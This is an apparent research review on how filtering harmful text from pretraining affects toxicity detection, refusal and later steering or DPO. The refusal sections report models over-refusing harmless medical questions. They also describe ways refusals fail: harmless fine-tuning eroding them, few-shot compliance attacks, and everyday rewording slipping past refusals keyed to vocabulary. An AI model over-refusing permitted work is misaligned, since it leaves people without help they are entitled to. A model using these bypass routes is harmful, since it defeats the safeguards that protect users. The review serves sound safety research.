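But at a cutoff of 0.3, the removed text probably included many documents that only discuss or quote abuse, and a model can learn about toxicity from those too. The experiment removed them along with the abusive documents, so it can't show which removal affected the models' ability to recognize toxicity.

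Before the test, every model was fine-tuned on labeled examples of toxic text, including the models pretrained on the most heavily filtered text. The experiment therefore measures how well pretraining prepares a model to become a toxicity detector. This is the right measure for a company that plans to build a dedicated moderation model, and the modest gaps suggest that fine-tuning makes up for most of the detection ability lost to filtering. The experiment is less informative about a general assistant that has to recognize abuse without special training.

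### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach, adding toxic text to clean text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a fully open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus a growing share of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, all without tags. The share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained two models at each step from different random starts. Holding the clean text constant ensured that no model did worse because it had seen less of it. But the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion.

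A toy experiment gave them a reason to expect an effect. They trained tiny networks on artificial sequences with 12 features to represent and only four dimensions to do it in, so that the features had to share directions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features overlapped heavily with others. As the researchers added more examples, the overlap fell toward the average for the rest, about 0.8. (With 12 directions in four dimensions, the lowest possible average is 0.43, so even the common features were far from cleanly separated.)

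To test detection in the real models, the researchers gave each one four worked examples and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text in the training data. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, hardly changed. Models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan, 32.8% with 20%, and 31.4% with 25%. These scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices, so they would not show much damage if there were any.

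This is good evidence that exposure to 4chan improves detection in a small model, but it doesn't show why. Besides being toxic, the posts are informal, slangy and argumentative, unlike most of C4. A model might get better at judging rude comments just by getting used to how people write on forums.

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) separated understanding harmful content from generating it. They took an earlier version of the Olmo model, whose developers had filtered its training text for toxicity, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit threads that had failed the toxicity filter. One model trained on all of the Reddit text. Another trained only on the sentences that a classifier rated non-toxic, which made up a little under half of it.

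Training on full Reddit threads improved recognition, but training on only the harmless sentences did not. The model therefore needed some exposure to the toxic sentences, not just familiarity with the forum. The comparison is imperfect because the model trained only on harmless sentences also saw less Reddit text, and removing sentences from a thread makes the rest harder to follow. It is still the most direct evidence that models learn to recognize toxic language by exposure to it.

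Wang and colleagues also trained a model with the toxic sentences in its context, but only to predict the harmless text around them. This model recognized toxicity better than the one trained on the same threads in the ordinary way. The Bayesian argument derives its detector from a model that can write both kinds of text, but evidently a model can also learn to recognize toxic text without being taught to produce it.

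### What a probe can and can't show

Wang and colleagues used a linear probe, as Li and colleagues did in a further experiment, rather than asking their models whether a comment was toxic. A probe measures something different from a moderation test.

When a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "toxic" if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers collect activations for thousands of labeled texts and choose the weights that best separate toxic texts from harmless ones. If such a simple classifier works on new texts, the activations contain the distinction in an accessible form.

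Wang and colleagues trained their probes on the model's last-layer activations for 8,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and tested them on another 2,000. They repeated the pretraining three times for each method, with different selections of Reddit text. After the models were further trained to follow instructions, the probes improved for every model, including those that had seen no toxic Reddit text. The models that had read toxic text without learning to write it kept their lead over the ordinary ones.

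Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of their model's attention heads, the components that pick out information from earlier in the text. The model has 24 layers with 16 heads each. They used 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, four fifths for training the probes and the rest for testing. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan data than on the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, p = 0.0002).

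The p-value is low, but the effect is small. The p-value also supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because the test compares the heads of only two models. Heads in the same network develop together, so hundreds of them are not hundreds of independent trials of how 4chan data affects a model. Li and colleagues care more about the most accurate heads, and the model trained on 4chan had more heads with unusually high accuracy. Their steering method adjusts only the most accurate heads, so it is helped more by a few very accurate ones than by a small improvement in all of them.

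They also looked up the 50 words closest to the probe's toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 11 as toxic in the model trained on 4chan and about 6 in the other. The first list includes "stupid" and "mock", and the second includes "hate" and "fool". Both also contain many fragments with no clear meaning, so the counts depend a good deal on which entries the reader judges to be toxic.

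A probe can detect knowledge that a moderation test would miss. A small model may represent toxicity well but fail the test because it can't follow the instructions. A probe also shows where in the model the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text is represented, which helps anyone who wants to intervene on it. But the researchers supply the labels and the probe does the classifying, so a good probe score doesn't mean that the model uses the distinction when it answers a question or generates text.

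How much this matters depends on what the developer wants. A company that runs its own model can use a probe as a moderation filter that takes little compute, and the probe's accuracy is what matters for that purpose. If the company wants the model itself to notice that a request is abusive and respond sensibly, it needs to test the model's behavior.

### Moderation by a tagged model

None of these experiments used tags. Gao and colleagues used web addresses as tags, but their toxicity test scored only the text that the models wrote. Prabhumoye and colleagues came closest to directly testing moderation by a tagged model. They compared tagged, filtered and ordinary models on four questions from Social Bias Frames: whether a post is offensive, whether it is an intentional insult, whether its language is lewd, and whether it is offensive to a group or to an individual.

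They gave each model 32 worked examples and no fine-tuning. The score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For a yes-or-no question, this is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50. These are the averages over the four questions for the longer of their training runs:

| Model size | Ordinary | Filtered | Tagged with a score | Tagged with an instruction |
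|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 50.0 | 52.2 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 53.8 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 54.9 |
| 8.3 billion | 54.7 | 61.0 | not trained | 61.7 |

We can learn almost nothing from the two smaller sizes, because all the models at those sizes scored close to guessing and their scores varied for no obvious reason. For instance, the 1.3-billion-parameter model with score tags got 57.2 after a shorter training run and 53.5 after the longer one. The 357-million-parameter model dropped to 47.6, worse than guessing, when the researchers put score tags on more of the clean text.

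The first noticeable difference appears at 8.3 billion parameters, where the tagged model beat the ordinary one by seven points, although both were trained on the same toxic text. If that result holds up, the label itself improved recognition, as the Bayesian argument predicts. But the filtered model, which was trained on none of the samples scored as toxic, also beat the ordinary model by more than six points. If recognition depended on exposure, one would expect the filtered model to do worse.

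Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that the clean replacement samples helped, because the filtered model had as much training as the others and would have assigned toxic sentences a lower probability. That crude signal may have been enough for detection. When they removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, the resulting model's detection score fell by 8%. This drop may not show that lost exposure to toxic text hurt detection. The model had 357 million parameters, and if its baseline was near 50 like the others of that size, 8% is only about four points, roughly the size of the unexplained swings.

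The test also depends on more than recognizing toxicity. Longpre and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which had 1.5 billion parameters, scored around 90 on the offensiveness question from the same dataset. The two studies may have used different metrics, but the gap between 90 and 54 is too wide for that to explain. Most of it probably reflects how hard it is for a small model to work out a task from 32 examples in its prompt, which could easily hide differences in how well models recognize toxicity.

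Prabhumoye and colleagues left their tags out of the detection test, so it doesn't use the one thing that distinguishes a tagged model from the others. A fairer experiment would run each comment through the model twice, once after the toxic label and once after the non-toxic one, and compare the resulting odds with a probe on a filtered model. Anyone who already has the models could do this without new pretraining. So far, the claim that tagged models are better moderators is supported only by a plausible derivation and one comparison at one model size.

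### Recognizing a subject the model never studied

The evidence on toxic language favors exposure. Rathi and Radford studied how removing a body of knowledge affects recognition. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to make the models ignorant of it while leaving neighboring subjects such as biology intact. They counted symptoms, treatments, virology, immunology and neurology as medicine, but not public health or psychology.

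They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared an unfiltered baseline with three kinds of filtering:

- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier marks as medical.
- Loss masking keeps the documents but gives the model no training in predicting the medical tokens, which it can still read as context.
- Token removal goes further and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so that the model never reads it.

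The filters worked, as the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of questions from medical exams. One question was how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning. The baseline model correctly answered contaminated food, while the model with masked tokens answered bullying, peer pressure and social media.

The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to classify individual tokens as medical or not, and the probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on the baseline. The smallest models with token filtering lagged somewhat, but the gap closed as the models grew. Identifying a topic is the easiest kind of recognition, and it seems to require hardly any knowledge of the topic.

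Rathi and Radford propose that the filtered models separate text they have trained on from text they haven't. Such a model can easily detect medical text because the words are unfamiliar. They suggest that toxicity is different because the words in a toxic sentence mostly appear in harmless sentences too, so the model has to judge how familiar words fit together. This would reconcile their result with those of Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues. It is harder to reconcile with the large filtered model of Prabhumoye and colleagues, which did well on toxicity, apparently by using unfamiliarity in a similar way.

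If filtered models recognize medical text by its unfamiliarity, that cue should not help them distinguish two equally unfamiliar kinds of medical text. To check, Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers, both of which the filters were supposed to remove. Models with token filtering did substantially worse than the baseline. They could tell that a paper was medical but had trouble telling which field of medicine it covered.

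Document filtering did not have this effect, probably because it leaves a lot of medical text in the training data. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but about 77% contained at least one medical token, so the remaining documents would still have contained many scattered medical words. The model trained on them also gave a wrong answer about botulism, but the answer was on topic and mentioned salmonella, undercooked meat and toxins from fungi.

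Rathi and Radford ran the neurology test only on their smallest models, which have 61 million parameters. Models of that size did worse than larger ones on the broader task of distinguishing medical from non-medical text, so the weakness might shrink with scale. It might also persist, because a larger model that has never read about either field still has little basis for telling them apart.

Recognizing dangerous biology requires distinguishing risky from routine work on the same virus, which is a finer distinction than the one between neurology and infectious disease. The neurology result suggests that a model trained on token-filtered data would struggle with this, but that extrapolates from small models and a harmless pair of subjects. The toxicity tests don't help much either. ToxiGen requires a model to separate harmful from harmless statements about people, but telling an insult from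 a compliment draws on everyday language, which no toxicity filter removes.

### Intent and technique

Even less research has tested whether models recognize harmful intent. The closest test is judging whether a post is an intentional insult, and Prabhumoye and colleagues report the result only as an average with the other three tests. The insult test concerns the intent of someone who has already written something rude, whereas an assistant more often has to judge what a polite person plans to do with its answer. Training on text about frauds, stalkers and poisoners might improve that judgment, but training on 4chan seems unlikely to.

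Exposure almost certainly matters for the hardest ability, judging whether a dangerous procedure would work. The medical exams come closest to testing this ability because the model must pick the correct treatment or diagnosis from several plausible ones. Models trained on filtered text did little better than guessing, which is the result a developer hopes for when filtering out hazardous biology.

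## Testing whether a model must know harmful content to refuse it

Refusing a harmful request takes less knowledge than fulfilling it, but the results of two experiments seem to conflict on how much a model must have read to refuse. In one, a model pretrained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests than a model pretrained on everything. In the other, a model that had never read medical terms learned to refuse medical questions more readily than one that had.

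### Pretraining on safe text alone

Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters in three stages. They pretrained each model on a different selection of text, then fine-tuned it to follow instructions, with refusals making up about a tenth of the examples. Finally, they fine-tuned it on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, because earlier work had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. Each row of the table from the third onward adds something to the row above.

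| Pretraining text | Attack success after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Everything, without tags | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 (safe) | 43.8% |
| + rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| + refusals written from text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 23.0% |
| + harmfulness tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.3% |

The rewritten text puts harmful material in context. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The refusals are dialogues in which a harmful request is politely declined with a reason. The moral education text turns those dialogues into something like web articles. The rate after this last step is 20.0% in the paper's text but 23.0% in two of its charts. The paper also calls moral education the largest gain, which is wrong with either number, since rewriting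 lowered the rate by 10.2 points and adding the refusals lowered it by 8.5.

Only the top two rows test whether keeping harmful text helps, and the kept text had no tags. The filtered model complied 5 points more often. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns fails to learn how to respond to them. The two models averaged 42.8% and 42.7% on nine standard tests, so a loss of general ability doesn't explain the gap in compliance.

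The third row weakens the case for keeping the original text. That model was trained on harmful material only in rewritten form, and it still complied less often than the model trained on everything. So if a model needs something from harmful text, it may be familiarity with the subject, which a careful description can provide. The filter probably removed some such descriptions too. Text with a low but nonzero harm score presumably includes news reports and warnings, which show how people object to harmful things.

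None of the steps isolates the effect of the tag. The paper is unclear about whether the model that scored 23.0% had already been trained on tagged text. If it had, the whole drop to 8.3% comes from Safe Beam Search, which uses the tag's probability to choose among continuations. If it hadn't, the drop combines the effects of the search, the tag and the unsafe text that carries the tag.

Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tag only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining. The attack success rate was then about 30%, compared with about 8% when they used the tag in pretraining. But the 8% appears to come from the model trained with all of their interventions, so the two models probably also differed in the rewritten text, refusals and moral education.

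### What the math fine-tuning exposed

The same models' scores at each stage make it easier to see what the experiment measured:

| Model | After pretraining | After refusal training | After math fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with Safe Beam Search | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Refusal training worked almost perfectly on all three models, but training on the math problems then undid most of its effect. Each attack success rate returned to within 6 percentage points of its level after pretraining. This comparison is rough because the researchers tested the base models with harmful passages to complete instead of requests. Without the search, the rate for the safety-pretrained models rose from 0.7% to 23.0%, though Maini and colleagues call the increase for these models marginal.

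The final score therefore seems to measure mostly what a model does by default once its refusals have worn off. That matters for open-weight models, which people often fine-tune, but it is a separate question from whether a model needs to know harmful content to learn to refuse it. The scores by stage would help answer the second question if they included the model trained only on safe text, but they don't.

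How much fine-tuning weakens refusals also depends on the model. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but severely damaged the safety of Qwen2.5. A 5-point gap in one model family after training on one harmless dataset might be absent, or much larger, in another family.

O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on two of these 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on ordinary text and the other on filtered text. They also tested versions of both with added defenses, and graded replies to 250 harmful requests. On average, the filtered models were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt includes several examples of an assistant complying before the real request. They were slightly more resistant when the attacker fine-tuned them on 3,900 harmful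 examples. The few-shot result gives some support to the idea that exposure helps a model resist. But it comes from the same pair of pretrained models, so it can't rule out that chance variation in pretraining made this particular filtered model more vulnerable.

A model that complies with a harmful request may still recognize that it is harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fitted linear probes to three code-writing models' activations on 300 harmful and 300 benign cybersecurity requests, both before and after fine-tuning the models on harmful examples. The fine-tuned models overwhelmingly complied with the harmful requests, but probes on their later layers still separated harmful from benign requests with an AUC above 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning had broken the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

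Something similar may have happened to the models that learned math. The filtered model could have recognized harmful requests as well as the unfiltered one and still complied more often. Probing both models would settle this, and would take little compute once the models exist.

### Refusing a subject the model has never read about

Rathi and Radford tested refusal directly, using their 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with one of three filters to keep them from learning medicine. They took versions already trained to chat and fine-tuned them to give a one-sentence refusal to questions from HealthSearchQA, which contains health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and to answer questions from Alpaca normally. They had removed the medical questions from Alpaca. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, identify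 refusals of new questions from both sets.

- With token removal, where the model never reads medical tokens, it refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model. It showed no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.
- With loss masking, where the model reads medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, it refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. It did not refuse ordinary ones.
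- With document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that a model must have studied a subject to refuse questions about it. The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because it implies that the unfiltered model refused at most half of the medical questions right after fine-tuning on that task. Medicine is an easy topic to identify, so the fine-tuning was probably too light to teach the rule fully. Token removal helped the model learn the rule faster, and with longer training the unfiltered model might catch up.

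The poor result for document filtering may also depend on how the model has to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the model with document filtering rarely refused ordinary questions and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Token removal still performed much better. Developers should be cautious about generalizing from the token-removal result, because most filters in use remove whole documents.

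The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Rathi and Radford removed one topic, used only harmless questions, and tested the models immediately after refusal training. Maini and colleagues removed text about many kinds of harm, used harmful requests, and tested the models after the refusals had worn off. A developer has to decide which situation is more like their own. The obvious missing experiment is to give Rathi and Radford's medical models some math training and see which still refuse.

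### Seen and unseen words

Rathi and Radford attribute both the refusals and their probe results to medical words being unfamiliar to a filtered model. A model represents each token by a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. If the filter hides a medical term wherever it occurs, the model can't learn useful numbers for it, and the term stands out. Refusal training then only has to teach the model to refuse when terms are unfamiliar.

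This explains why token removal beat loss masking. Under loss masking, the model still reads medical terms and uses them to predict the words around them, so it becomes familiar with them. It is less clear why document filtering did worse than no filtering, since both models had seen medical terms. The better result with a single refusal token suggests that something about writing refusals in prose contributed to the problem.

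If the explanation is right, the refusals follow vocabulary and not danger, and one can predict where they will go wrong. Here are some invented questions for a model that has lost medicine to token removal and has learned to refuse medical questions:

| Question | Prediction if refusals follow unfamiliar words | Correct response under a ban on medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| What is the usual dose of warfarin? | Refuse | Refuse |
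| Gran's heart tablets have run out. Can she take mine? | Probably answer | Refuse |
| Write a limerick about a cardiologist who hates jogging. | Possibly refuse | Answer |
| What does "gules" mean on a coat of arms? | Refuse, if heraldry was rare in training | Answer |

The second and third questions mix familiar and unfamiliar material. A model that relies on vocabulary should refuse more often as the share of unfamiliar words rises, whatever the request is for. Someone could check this by taking one harmless request and adding medical terms a few at a time. For an attacker, the prediction is encouraging, because putting a request in everyday words would get past the refusal. (The model might then give a useless answer, but that is protection from ignorance and not from refusal.)

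Alpaca couldn't reveal mistakes of the last kind, because its questions are ordinary instructions about familiar things. The finding that the model didn't over-refuse therefore applies only to questions that were easy to tell apart from medical ones. A sharper test would use made-up disease names. If a model refuses "How do adults usually get florbinism?" as often as the same question about botulism, it is refusing because the word is unfamiliar, but if it refuses only the botulism question, it has learned something about medicine.

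Harmless questions within the removed subject are a bigger problem. Every question in HealthSearchQA is something a worried person might reasonably ask, and a perfect score in this experiment means refusing all of them. That was the right target for testing control over a topic, but a biology assistant that behaved this way would be useless to most of the people who need it. A narrower filter should lead to fewer of these refusals, because the model would still learn the subject's ordinary vocabulary.

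When Rathi and Radford asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models replied with temperatures, such as below 40°F for a cold and below 70°F for Covid. Refusing is also better than giving a nonsensical answer like this, but it still means the model can't help.

If this explanation is right, a developer will also have trouble when removing several subjects and wanting a different response to each. The developer might want the model to refuse questions about weapons, send verified security researchers to a more capable model, and respond to questions about suicide with sympathy and a crisis line. Unfamiliarity doesn't indicate which subject is involved. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects. Their probes support this, since models with token filtering had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.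 They correctly note that a blanket refusal doesn't require this distinction, but developers often want more than a blanket refusal.

### Whether biology filtering affects refusals

Since medicine was only a stand-in, it would be useful to know how models refuse after a developer has removed dangerous biology from the training data, but the main study of that kind doesn't measure this. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered biology models no formal instruction fine-tuning and tested their knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Wrong answers to those questions show that a model lacks knowledge, but they don't show whether it would refuse a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested refusals only on the small models from Maini and colleagues, whose filter targeted toxic and harmful text in general.

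*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that work with protein sequences. It describes filtering as the preferred safeguard for biological foundation models. For example, the training data for the genome model Evo 2 excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. These models complete biological sequences instead of holding conversations, so the study's results on capability are weak evidence about how an assistant responds to a request.

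The case for filtering biology data therefore rests on the model's lack of biology knowledge. The effect of this filtering on refusals is a guess based on results in medicine, which is reasonable for token removal but weak for document filtering.

### A test that could settle it

A high refusal rate on harmful requests means little if the model also refuses many harmless ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites OR-Bench, an earlier test of 32 models, in which the models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more benign ones. Maini and colleagues checked for over-refusal with 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics and reported no increase from safety pretraining, but in their introduction they concede a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal. They compared ordinary pretraining with the whole safety package, so the check can't show whether keeping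 or deleting flagged text makes over-refusal worse.

*BioTIER* is a good template for a stricter test. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144. Of the 398, 249 cover the most dangerous topics and 149 cover dual-use research that a developer might open to verified scientists. Some of the 144 are deliberately borderline requests for harmless, general or widely known information about a risky topic. Marshall and colleagues also varied the prompts' tone, length and directness, and sometimes hid the organism involved, so that a model can't do well by reacting to words like "weaponization".

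To find out whether exposure helps a model refuse, a developer could combine such prompts with the controls missing from the two experiments:

1. Pretrain one model on everything, one on filtered text, and one on the full text with tags. Use the same number of tokens for each, and repeat each run with a different random seed. Give all the models the same refusal training, but leave one category of harm out of it.
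2. Write prompts in matched sets, each with a harmful request, a harmless look-alike that uses the same technical terms, and a simple harmless question on the same subject. Add harmful requests in everyday language and harmless questions containing invented words.
3. Test every model after refusal training, again after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets, and once more with few-shot attacks. Test the tagged model with and without its steering method.
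4. Grade refusal, correctness and specificity separately, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Otherwise a confident but useless answer counts as a successful attack.
5. Fit a linear probe to each model to see whether its activations separate the harmful requests from their look-alikes.

The most useful single number is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on look-alikes. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 85% of look-alikes, while another refuses 80% and 5%. The second model is much better at telling the two apart, with a gap of 75 points compared with 10, although the first would look safer if one counted only harmful requests. Further refusal training could build on the second model's ability to distinguish them.

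Detecting a small difference in compliance between two models takes many prompts. If the models complied with 38.8% and 43.8% of 398 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 12 points, treating the two sets of answers as independent. The interval would exclude zero only with roughly 740 prompts per model. Comparing the models prompt by prompt can reduce that number, but only repeated pretraining can show how much two models differ by chance.

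Several patterns would indicate failure. A model that refuses harmless look-alikes as often as harmful requests has learned to avoid a topic. If it also refuses questions with invented words, it is probably refusing because the words are unfamiliar. If a model refuses technical requests but accepts the same requests in everyday language, attackers can easily get around its refusals by rewording them. A model that refuses every category of harm in its refusal training but not the one left out has learned a list of forbidden subjects without a general idea of harm.

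The probe helps explain why a model complies with harmful requests. If a filtered model complies more often than an unfiltered one and its probe is also worse at separating harmful requests from look-alikes, that would support the claim that refusal depends on exposure. If its probe is just as good, the model has the information it needs, and the developer should work on the refusal training before putting harmful text back into the corpus.

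## Testing how the model responds to later alignment training

A model may comply with both harmful requests and harmless look-alikes even when a probe shows that it can distinguish them. The developer then has to change its behavior by training it further or by adjusting its activations while it generates text. Defenders of keeping flagged text say that these corrections work better on a model trained on that text. Testing this claim requires measuring steerability, which is how far a method changes the model's behavior for a given loss of general ability. The measure has to include that loss because damaging a model until it writes gibberish also makes it harmless.

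### Overlapping directions

Li and colleagues explain this by entanglement, the largest overlap between a concept's direction in the model's activations and any other concept's. If a developer pushes the activations one unit along the direction for toxicity, v_t, they also move by v_t · v_j along the direction for another concept, v_j. This product is zero when the two directions are at right angles, so the push doesn't affect the other concept. If the product is 0.8, the push moves the other concept 0.8 times as far as it moves toxicity.

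Entanglement does not depend on the sign of the overlap because a product of −1 is as bad as +1. At −1, suppressing one concept strengthens the other by the same amount.

Three directions in a plane show the effect of crowding. If their lines are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. Lowering the entanglement of one direction from there raises it for the other two. If two of the lines are 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third has an entanglement of only 0.17, but the other two have 0.94. A developer who wants to suppress toxicity would want the toxicity direction to be the third.

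For N features in M dimensions, a result known as the Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest entanglement E_i among them:

max E_i ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

With 3 features in 2 dimensions, this gives 0.5, the value for the evenly spaced lines. For the toy experiment's 12 features in 4 dimensions, it gives √(8/44), or about 0.43.

In that experiment, rare features overlapped more than common ones, as the theory predicts. But making a feature common only reduced its overlap to the ordinary level of about 0.8, nearly twice the theoretical minimum. The experiment also used 12 artificial sequences, so its results may not carry over to toxicity in a language model. In the larger Olmo models, probes became slightly more accurate with 4chan data. But a probe's accuracy only measures how well a direction separates toxic from harmless text, not which other concepts lie along it. The case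 for steerability therefore depends on the results of steering the models.

### Steering the activations

Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which does not change the model's parameters. It uses linear probes to find the attention heads whose activations best separate toxic from harmless text, then shifts those activations away from toxicity as the model generates text. They adjusted 30 of the 384 heads, at three strengths.

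The researchers gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 100. They measured general ability by the model's average loss in predicting ordinary web text, where lower is better. A loss of 2.60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.85 corresponds to about 17.

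Without steering, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan data rose from 0% to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10%, then increased again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. The researchers chose the 10% model for their main comparison:

| Pretraining text | Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
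| Clean | Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt asking for respectful text | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
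| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The fair comparison is between models with similar losses. Comparing the two "strong steering" rows makes the 4chan model look better than it is, because strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. This larger increase doesn't fit the theory well, since steering along a less entangled direction should raise the loss less. Perhaps the same setting steers a model more strongly when its toxicity signal is stronger.

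Under medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. The 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). To compare the models at equal loss, linear interpolation between the clean model's medium and strong results gives scores of about 21.4 on ToxiGen and 14.7 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.85. At that loss, the 4chan data gave a large advantage on ToxiGen and practically none on RealToxicityPrompts.

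The 4chan model looks better under weak steering, which a developer would also prefer. At a loss of 2.65, it scored 16.25 and 20.09. The same straight-line estimate for the clean model is about 34.5 and 23.9, so the 4chan model had lower, better scores on both benchmarks with almost no decline in general ability.

The gain may be larger on ToxiGen because it covers abuse of demographic groups, which is common on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Li and colleagues also trained their head probes on ToxiGen statements, so the steering was probably better suited to that benchmark.

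### Fine-tuning and preference training

Most developers correct a model by changing its parameters. Li and colleagues tried two common ways of doing this, using general-purpose datasets for both rather than data aimed at toxicity. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

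| Share of 4chan data | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the amount of 4chan data made little difference. Going from 0% to 10% lowered the ToxiGen score from 39.27 to 37.62, too small a gain to justify adding toxic text. But before fine-tuning, the 10% model was eight points more toxic than the 0% model, so fine-tuning removed all of the added toxicity.

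DPO produced a much larger difference. The model trained with 10% toxic text scored 27.45 on ToxiGen and 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 38.86 and 29.67 for the clean model. Their losses were nearly equal, at 2.73 and 2.71. The clean model needed strong steering to reach a similar RealToxicityPrompts score, with a loss of 2.88. This is the study's best evidence for keeping toxic text, because the advantage appears on both benchmarks with almost no reduction in general ability.

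*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) suggests one possible reason why DPO gained so much more. It compared four existing models before and after DPO training against toxicity. The neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity direction accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. About half of these moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it back a little. Editing the activations according to each neuron's alignment with the toxicity direction gave a similar or larger reduction without any training. If DPO works largely by pushing along that direction, a clearer direction might help it. But Yang and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, so the link to 4chan is a guess.

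The style of the added toxic text, rather than entanglement, could explain the result. All of that text came from one forum with a recognizable style, and DPO, which rewards polite, well-organized answers, may have taught the model to stop writing like a 4chan poster. Most toxic text in a web corpus is scattered across many sources and mixed with harmless writing, so a developer who simply leaves it in might get a smaller benefit. Adding the same amounts of toxic text from many sources would show how much the benefit depends on the forum.

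The 10% model also trained on roughly a tenth more text than the clean one. This probably doesn't explain its steerability, because its loss before any correction was slightly worse. A more serious limitation is that the models were small, with only two per mixture. The researchers also picked 10% because it did best on ToxiGen under steering, which makes that result look somewhat better than it should, though the DPO scores at 15% are almost identical to those at 10%.

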